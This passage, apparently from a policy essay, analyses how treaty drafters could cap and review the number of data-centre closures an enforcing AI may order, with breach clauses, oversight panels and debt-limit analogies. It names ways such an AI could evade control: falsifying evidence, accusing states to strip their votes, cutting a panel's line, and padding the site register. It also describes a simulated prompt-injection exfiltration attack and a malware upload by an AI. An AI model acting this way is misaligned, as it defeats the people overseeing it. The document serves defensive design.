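Because this is a straight line, the best ceiling is always at one end of the range. If k is greater than b², the drafters should set the ceiling at 1 − b, as before, and omit the breach clause. If k is less than b², they should lower the ceiling to √k and require proof of any need above 2√k.

The reason is that b² is the loss from letting the AI do what it prefers, and k is the loss from checking it. With a bias of 0.1, the breach clause replaces the margin when k is below 0.01. If k is 0.0025, the best ceiling falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0023, but the AI has to prove its need in 90% of cases. Beshkar and Bond find a similar all-or-nothing switch when every level of pressure is equally likely and the government's wishes move closer to the common interest as pressure rises. Under other conditions, a margin and a breach clause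 can coexist.

The paper's more general result is that cheaper verification never calls for a higher ceiling. Margin is the better form of flexibility when the agent's wishes are close to everyone else's, and verification is better when they are far apart.

The data fit this pattern. In 2007, tariffs were below the ceiling on 54% of about 416,000 product lines from 106 WTO members, but those lines accounted for only 22% of imports. The 24% of lines with tariffs at the ceiling accounted for 65%. Between 1995 and 2010, governments started cases for safeguards, which let them breach the ceiling, on 0.39% of lines and adopted safeguards on 0.16%. The chance of a safeguard rose with a country's share of world imports of the product, from about 0.05% at the 5th percentile to 1% at the 95th. Countries had less room below the ceiling, and used safeguards more, where their tariffs could do more harm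 to others.

Adoption may be low because governments rarely need safeguards, or because investigations are so slow and expensive that governments give up. They can also use other measures, such as duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. So drafters cannot infer from the 0.16% figure how often a well-designed breach clause should come into use.

### What a breach clause does to the figure

Need in the data-centre example is not equally likely to take every value, so the shortage rule is a better guide there than the straight line. Suppose that a missed run is 99 times as harmful as a spare permission, and that the breach clause lets a share r of the extra closures through in time. Each closure above the ceiling then prevents only (1 − r) times as much harm as before. If the clause itself costs nothing and never lets a wrongful closure through, the best ceilings are:

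| Needed closures that the breach clause allows in time | Ceiling, lognormal | Ceiling, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 54 |
| 1 in 2 | 21 | 34 |
| 9 in 10 | 12 | 12 |

With a reliable breach clause, most of the margin is unnecessary, and so is most of the disagreement between the two forecasts over where to set the ceiling. Drafters who cannot agree on how long the tail is may find it easier to agree on a ceiling of 12 and a procedure for exceeding it. They would need that procedure about once a decade, compared with one to three times a century under a ceiling of 26.

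The drafters should not rely on a breach clause that takes too long to use. Trade officials can spend months on an investigation because a struggling industry will usually survive that long, but a banned training run may finish before then. If the clause allows none of the extra closures in time, the shortage under a ceiling of 12 will be as large as it would be without the clause.

Beshkar and Bond also assume that verification reveals the truth. An AI that wants something very different from what the drafters want has more reason to falsify the evidence, so verification may become less reliable in the cases where more of it is needed under their model. The evidence has to come from meters and inspectors the AI doesn't control.

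### Who gains from a breach

*Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard, 2020) shows how a breach clause in a trade agreement can create the political pressure that triggers it. If pressure is enough to allow a higher tariff, an industry that wants the tariff will apply the pressure, whether or not imports are hurting it. The clause, which economists had often described as relief for a government under intense political pressure, then provides no real flexibility, because industries will always invoke it.

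Buzard argues that this explains why WTO safeguards, and the size of the barrier they permit, depend on measurable economic injury. This is a theoretical result, and measurable triggers also deny relief to a government that faces real political pressure but no measurable injury.

A good trigger for allowing an enforcing AI extra closures would be a reading from an independent meter that exceeds a stated number of megawatts for a stated number of hours, at a site with no valid exemption. The AI should get one extra closure for each confirmed site. "A grave threat to the treaty" would be a worse trigger, because a state that wanted its rival's data centres shut could claim there was one, and so could an AI that wanted more authority.

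Such a trigger would weaken the decoy plan described earlier, because each decoy that meets it would also raise the ceiling by one. But the trigger won't show what a computer is calculating, and a lawful run may draw as much power as a banned one, so somebody still has to apply the purpose test.

### Closing first and reviewing later

Hospital staff often have to act before anyone can check their reasons. Many patient-record systems let them override a refusal in an emergency ("breaking the glass") and log the override for later review. In 2006, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The recorded reasons were often ready-made or uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to check properly for misuse.

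The staff may not have been prying. If ordinary permissions don't fit the work, people have to override them to do their jobs, and the few improper overrides are hard to spot among thousands of proper ones. An AI that enforces rules would create the same problem if its ceiling were close to its expected need.

Reviewers' capacity therefore limits how many closures above the ceiling the mandate can allow. Suppose a large state repudiates the treaty and starts 60 banned runs. Under a ceiling of 26, the AI would need 34 extra closures at once. If inspectors can examine five sites a day, the last site would wait a week for a decision. If unconfirmed closures lapse after three days, inspectors could examine only 15 sites before the rest reopened.

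Review afterwards also doesn't help when the harm can't be undone, which is another reason to keep sites that run hospital systems off breakers the AI controls.

### A soft limit below a hard one

A mandate can also have two ceilings. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, trace this idea to a 2007 access-control model by Pau-Chen Cheng and others. The system in that model freely allows requests below a soft boundary and refuses those above a hard one. For a request between the two, it deducts the risk from the user's limited budget.

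Parkinson and colleagues propose a version for AI agents. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can lease more within limits its owner has set. Each minute of an extra permission uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. In their example, permission to write uses three times as much of the budget as permission to read. The extra permissions lapse when the lease ends or the budget runs out, whether or not the agent cooperates.

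The amount deducted from the budget also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of powers. The basic amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already held in that session. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to change or send things outside. The deduction is 1.5 times the basic amount for an agent with one of the three, and three times for an agent with two. The system refuses the third however much budget remains.

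In a simulated example, an agent reads hostile text with instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories, one at a time, until its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. It then loses access to all eight. It is never able to publish anything, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The owner receives one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, which makes the attack much easier to see.

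Nobody has tested the full design, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers as illustrations. They warn that an attacker could drain the budget to block legitimate work, much as decoy runs would exhaust a ceiling. The budget limits how much extra power an agent holds and for how long, but it does not directly limit harm. They would put irreversible acts behind the hard limit or require approval for each one.

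An enforcing AI could have a budget of extra site-days. If it may hold up to three extra sites shut for one day each, a budget of 12 site-days a year lets it use the full allowance four times. The drafters should still include those three sites when they calculate the worst case, because if the purpose test fails, the AI can still make any closure that doesn't require permission, even one the mandate calls an exception.

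### When approval becomes a habit

Requiring proof first and reviewing afterwards both depend on people who will sometimes refuse, and the evidence from coding agents is discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, and warned of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

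Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

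Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the member states would. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that frequent requests make approval less meaningful. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, but people seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

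Adding more people may make things worse, because majority voting helps only when each member is more likely than not to be right. Suppose five officials vote on each breach, and each approves 86% of wrongful requests, as the testers did. If they decide independently, a majority would approve about 98% of wrongful requests. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to about 47%, still far too high.

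Automated checkers are not an easy substitute. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the checker in Anthropic's earlier report missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. The checker did worse when it could read the agent's explanations, so Anthropic showed it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Officials who judge a breach should likewise see the meter readings before the AI's argument.

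Drafters can test the officials as Anthropic tested its users, by including a false request in a drill and counting how many refuse it. They should do this regularly because, if real breaches occur only once a decade, the officials will have had almost no practice, even though they won't be tired of requests.

### Breaking the law and asking forgiveness

Some lawyers think a constitution should not contain a breach clause. In 2003 the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed an "extra-legal measures" model, under which officials may break the law in a grave emergency if they believe it necessary to protect the public, but must openly admit what they did. The public, or its representatives, then decide whether to punish or forgive them.

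Thomas Jefferson had made a similar argument in 1810, in a letter to John Colvin. He held that saving the country is a higher duty than obeying the written law, and that an officer who breaks the law for that reason must accept the risk of being judged for it. In one of his examples, his own administration bought military supplies without an appropriation when war with Britain seemed likely in 1807, and Congress approved the purchase afterwards. He did not extend the argument to minor officials, or to cases where there was time to follow the law.

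The advantage of this design is that the rule stays strict. Officials who know they may be punished will break it only when they are fairly sure others will agree with them. But a legal breach clause gives them a defence in advance, and Article 48 showed how broadly lawyers can interpret such a clause.

But the uncertainty also deters justified breaches, because an official may let a banned run finish rather than risk prison. Forgiveness can become routine too, as the letters to the Bank of England did. And the public may judge the breach by its outcome. If the official shuts a site and no catastrophe follows, some people will conclude that the closure worked and others that it was unnecessary.

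This design can only work for people, because the threat of punishment would not deter an AI. Teaching an AI that it may break the rule for a good enough reason would also undo the advantage of a strict rule. If the drafters want to leave room for unlawful breaches, they need to give people a manual switch outside the AI's control.

### Making an emergency harder to extend

A breach of the ceiling also needs an end. After the September 2001 attacks, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority each time the legislature extends emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months, but the next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%.

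If the treaty has 20 member states, successive extensions would need 11, 12, 14 and 16 votes. At the first vote, nine states could oppose the emergency without ending it, but after six months any five could end it. The extra power also expires if nobody acts, whereas a decree under Article 48 stayed in force unless a majority voted against it, so a dissolved or divided Reichstag could not end it.

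One objection is that some emergencies last, and five states that host banned runs could end the extra closures while their runs continued. It is still safer to let every state vote, including those under suspicion. The AI supplies much of the evidence for suspicion, so if suspected states lost their votes, it could remove its opponents from the vote by accusing them, as the arrests of 1933 removed deputies from the Reichstag. It is also safer to calculate the required majority from all 20 states, not just those present, and accept that a minority may sometimes end an emergency too soon.

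Rising majorities are too slow for the first decision on a 27th site. They are better suited to deciding whether to continue a temporary increase in the ceiling after the first few weeks.

### Who should authorise a breach

One argument for letting the enforcing AI authorise its own breaches of the ceiling is that it will often know about a banned run before anyone else and can act without waiting for a person. Another is that a cheating state might bribe or attack the people who would otherwise decide.

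The ceiling exists for cases where the AI's judgement of purpose has failed, but the AI would use that same judgement to decide whether to lift it. This problem outweighs the advantages above. If the AI believes false evidence that a site hosts a banned run, it will also believe that the run justifies a breach. Mythos 5 uploaded the malware because of one mistaken belief, that the internet was simulated.

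Bias makes this worse. In Beshkar and Bond's model, a government wants to breach its ceiling more often than is good for everyone, because it doesn't count the harm to other countries. So the best rule sets a higher threshold for breaching than the government would choose. An AI that wants to shut slightly more sites than it should would have the same reason to breach its ceiling too readily.

A second AI would be an improvement only if its errors were independent of the first AI's, which is unlikely if it reads the same evidence or comes from the same developer. It could still be useful as a first check that can refuse a request to exceed the ceiling but can't approve one.

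The member states together have the best claim to decide, since they agreed to the treaty, but they can't hold a vote in an hour. They should delegate the first decision to a small panel that is always on duty. Its members should have to give reasons under their own names, and none should come from the state that hosts the site or from a state whose companies would gain from the closure. The AI must have no influence over who is appointed, and no control over the panel's power supply or communications.

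With the earlier numbers, the drafters might set the ordinary ceiling at 12. The AI could immediately close up to three more sites, but each would reopen after a day unless the panel confirmed the closure. If the panel approved in advance, the AI could close up to 30 sites in total, the most wrongful closures the states could tolerate. The member states would vote on whether to continue the increase beyond two weeks. Nobody could authorise the AI to close a 31st site. States would have to send their own police, which is slower but leaves the decision with people who can refuse to carry it out.

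If the panel doesn't answer, the AI should have no more than the three extra closures. If it could treat silence as approval, it would have a reason to cut the panel's telephone line, and so would any state that wanted a rival's sites shut.

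## Review and revise the ceiling

The ceiling of 26 sites came from a forecast, and forecasts go out of date. Suppose the lognormal forecast is right at first, but legitimate need then grows by 10% a year as computing power gets cheaper and more operators can afford a banned run. In the first year, need has about a 1% chance of exceeding the ceiling. The median yearly peak doubles from four sites to eight in a little over seven years, which raises that yearly chance to about 7%. A second doubling raises it to more than 25%.

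A ceiling can also become too high. Hospitals might move their records into data centres that used to do only research, and wrongly closing one would then do more harm than the drafters assumed.

If the member states can't amend the mandate, they can't correct these errors, which keep growing if the mandate lasts indefinitely. But if they can easily raise the figure whenever the AI runs out of closures, the figure won't restrain the AI when restraint matters most. These two problems appear in a European rule on AI models, whose figure nobody changes, and in the United States debt limit, which legislators always raise.

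### The United States debt limit

Congress sets a legal maximum for the total debt of the United States government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025), Congress changed this limit 104 times between the end of the Second World War and December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2025) lists 63 laws since 1978. At least 45 of them set a higher figure than the last one, and none set a lower figure. Most of the others extended an expiry date or suspended the limit. Over that period the limit rose about 55-fold, from $752 billion to $41.1 trillion.

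Congress decides on taxes and spending separately from the debt limit, so by the time borrowing nears the limit, the government already has bills to pay. Refusing to raise the limit would mean default, which the U.S. Treasury says would be catastrophic. Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017, since updated) describes the most recent episode. Borrowing reached the limit in January 2025, and the Treasury began special accounting measures to conserve cash. In May it warned Congress that it would probably be unable to pay all its bills on time from August, and in July Congress raised the limit by $5 trillion.

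The debt limit does have some effect, because each increase gives legislators a chance to bargain. A 1979 increase came in a law that required Congress and the president to present balanced budgets for 1981 and 1982. The Congressional Research Service points out that small increases give the limit more influence over budget debates but require more votes. Those votes can do damage, and research suggests the 2011 dispute slowed economic growth in the second half of that year. A ceiling that worked this way would make the member states discuss the AI's record regularly, but it wouldn't limit the number of wrongful closures if the purpose test failed.

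The law that ended the 2011 dispute let the debt limit rise in stages, by $2.1 trillion in all, once the president certified that the debt was within $100 billion of it. An equivalent ceiling for the AI would rise by five sites whenever the AI had only one closure left. Until the increases ran out, the ceiling would slow the AI without stopping it.

The member states should find it easier than Congress to refuse an increase, because they haven't committed to the closures. But they will find it hard if the AI has just reported a banned run that it has no permission to stop.

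### The European Union's compute threshold

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This figure determines which models face extra duties and is not a permission ceiling, but a treaty banning very large training runs would need a similar figure to define them.

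Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that may have. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

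Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the computing used in the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold each year, or tenfold about every 18 months. The first known model above 10^26 operations came out in February 2025. The report projects a median of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

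The European Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission has no deadline like the default date that makes Congress act on the debt limit, since a delay only adds more models to the list.

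It isn't obvious that the Commission should raise the threshold, even though the number of models above it is a reason to do so. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations may be more dangerous than an old one. That is a reason to leave the threshold alone or even lower it.

The AI's ceiling also depends on how the treaty defines a banned run. If the treaty bans all runs above a fixed number of operations, more operators will be able to afford such a run each year, and the AI will need more closures even if operators are no more inclined to cheat. The states should recalculate the ceiling whenever they revise the definition.

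### Indexing, expiry dates and reauthorisation

Drafters could index the ceiling to something measurable, so that it changes without a vote. A ceiling of 26 closures is about 22% of the 120 data centres that could host a banned run. If there were 240 such sites, the same percentage would allow 52 closures.

An index helps only if it tracks legitimate need. United States debt fell from 118% of the economy's yearly output in 1946 to 32% in 1981, and was back up to 125% in 2025. A limit of 120% of output, set in 1946, would have allowed the government in 1981 to nearly quadruple its debt. Indexing can also raise the ceiling above the harm that states could survive. States that could survive 30 wrongful closures out of 120 sites might not survive 52 out of 240, so an indexed ceiling needs a fixed maximum too. And if the AI keeps the register of data centres, it can raise its own ceiling by adding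 sites to the register.

A treaty could also define a banned run relative to other models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. If a treaty banned only runs that would rank in the top ten, a run of a dangerous size would become legal as soon as ten larger models existed.

The most important part of an expiry rule is the default that applies if nobody renews the ceiling. If the AI lost all its power, a state that wanted to cheat would only have to delay the vote, and if the limit disappeared, the AI could shut any number of sites. It would also be a mistake to reset the ceiling to match whatever the AI did during a suspension, as happens with the US debt limit. Congress has suspended that limit eight times since 2013, and at the end of each suspension it resets to cover whatever the government borrowed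 in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). An AI that shut 70 sites during a suspension would likewise have a new ceiling of 70. It would be safer for an expired ceiling to fall to a modest figure such as 12, which is enough in about nine years out of ten.

Frequent expiry dates make renewal routine. Between 9 August and 5 November 1990, Congress passed seven debt-limit laws, four of which only postponed the existing limit's expiry.

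With scheduled reauthorisation, the states would vote on the ceiling every few years, whether or not the AI was close to it. They could then discuss the figure outside a crisis, and would have to reconsider it even if nobody had complained. In quiet years they might approve it without much thought, but if the ceiling also had an expiry date, the old figure would at least not continue by default. Some reviews shouldn't wait for the schedule. For example, if the developer replaces the AI's underlying model, earlier measurements of its bias may no longer apply.

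### Easy to lower, hard to raise

The drafters could also make the ceiling easier to lower than to raise. Among 20 member states, for example, 11 votes might be enough to lower it, while raising it might take 16. (This concerns the permanent ceiling, whereas the rising majorities described earlier apply to extending an emergency.)

One reason for this asymmetry is that states can restore power they have withheld, but an AI with more power may be able to resist losing it. Another is that requests for an increase tend to come during a crisis, when the AI supplies much of the evidence and the states have little time to check it.

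The objection to this rule is that it can leave the AI with too few closures to stop cheating. After ten quiet years, 11 states might cut the ceiling from 26 to four because the spare closures look useless. If cheating then resumes, any five states, including those that host banned runs, can block an increase.

The ceiling can also drift down without anyone intending it. Suppose the proposal at each yearly review is equally likely to raise or lower the ceiling by two sites, and the states approve 60% of the cuts but only 20% of the increases. The ceiling then falls by 0.4 sites a year on average, from 26 to about 16 after 25 years.

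Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring 16 votes for any cut below 12 sites. They could also set any cut that passes with fewer than 16 votes to expire after a year. If missed runs are the only possible catastrophe, though, drafters have little reason to make the ceiling easier to lower than to raise.

### Permissions that end with the task

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends applying least privilege continuously, so that an agent's permissions change as its task does and any expansion needs explicit authorisation. It also describes an Amazon practice in which a system automatically loses autonomy after a security alert. The statement calls its findings on agents exploratory, and they concern agents that work for organisations, not agents that coerce states. Automatically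 reducing an enforcing AI's autonomy would be risky, because a state could fake a security alert just before starting a banned run.

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for coding agents. An agent might start with access to one file, get permission to edit a second when the task requires it, and lose that permission when the tests pass. The system acts on a trusted event, such as a test it ran itself, rather than on the agent's claim to have finished.

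On one set of tasks, agents succeeded 21% of the time with only their starting permissions, 87% when they could request temporary ones, and 97% under a broad fixed list. Santos-Grueiro also compared the system with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reuse an expired permission, the original system refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't show how often agents would misuse leftover permissions.

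In tests on real software projects, making permissions expire reduced the number of tasks agents completed from all 42 to 31. Some permissions ended too early. In other cases, the rules gave the agent no way to get a permission back, or the agent didn't ask.

An emergency increase in the AI's ceiling could work similarly. It should end when inspectors certify that the banned runs that caused the emergency have stopped, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The panel on duty should be able to restore the increase quickly, since the 11 failed tasks suggest that some increases will end too soon.

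### Signs that the ceiling is wrong

At each review, the states will have a record of what the AI did and what it asked to do. Each piece of evidence in that record has more than one explanation.

| What the record shows | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI often reaches the ceiling | The ceiling is too low | The AI exaggerates, a state is starting decoys, or inspectors are slow to certify that runs have ended |
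| The AI never uses much of the margin | The ceiling is too high | The rare bad year hasn't come yet, or the spare closures deter cheating |
| The panel grants many requests for a breach | The ceiling is too low | The panel approves requests out of habit |
| The AI hardly ever requests a breach | The ceiling is high enough | The procedure is too slow to be worth using |
| The AI wins nearly every dispute over purpose | Its closures are justified | Reviewers can't check its evidence |
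| The AI loses many disputes over purpose | It shuts sites it shouldn't | Reviewers demand more proof than anyone could collect in time |

A large part of the margin can go unused for decades even if the ceiling is right. Under the lognormal forecast, the yearly peak is 15 sites or fewer in about 95% of years, so there is a 36% chance that it will stay at or below 15 for 20 years in a row. The AI would then never have used 11 of the 22 closures in its margin. That would not make those closures wasteful, because they are meant for the rare years when the peak is higher.

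Reaching the ceiling often is just as ambiguous because, as in the textbook case, an AI that exaggerates will sometimes reach even the best possible ceiling without needing to. Suppose the AI appears to need more than 26 closures in two years out of ten. The chance of at least two such years is about 0.4% under the lognormal forecast and 3.5% under the Pareto. This is evidence for the Pareto, but it would be surprising under either forecast, so reviewers should rule out decoys and exaggeration before they raise the ceiling.

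The number of refused requests is also hard to interpret. Santos-Grueiro compared two systems that allowed exactly the same actions, but one showed the agent a longer menu of possible requests. On one set of tasks, the longer menu led to 84 refusals and the shorter one to 67. On another set, the longer menu led to fewer refusals, 39 compared with 48.

Independent inspections can help distinguish these explanations. Inspectors should examine a random sample of the sites the AI shut, including those whose owners didn't object, and a sample of those it would have shut if the ceiling had allowed it. If they find banned runs at nine in ten sites in the second sample, the ceiling is probably too low, but if they find them at only three in ten, raising it would mostly add wrongful closures. The inspections would also show whether the AI wins disputes because it is right.

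Reviewers will also hear more about a ceiling that is too low than about one that is too high. Santos-Grueiro points out that a permission that ends too early leaves a visibly unfinished task, while leftover authority is hidden. The AI will report every banned run that it had no permission to stop, but nobody will report permission for an extra closure that the AI has not yet misused. Before each review, the states should therefore agree on which findings would lead them to lower the ceiling and which would lead them to raise it.
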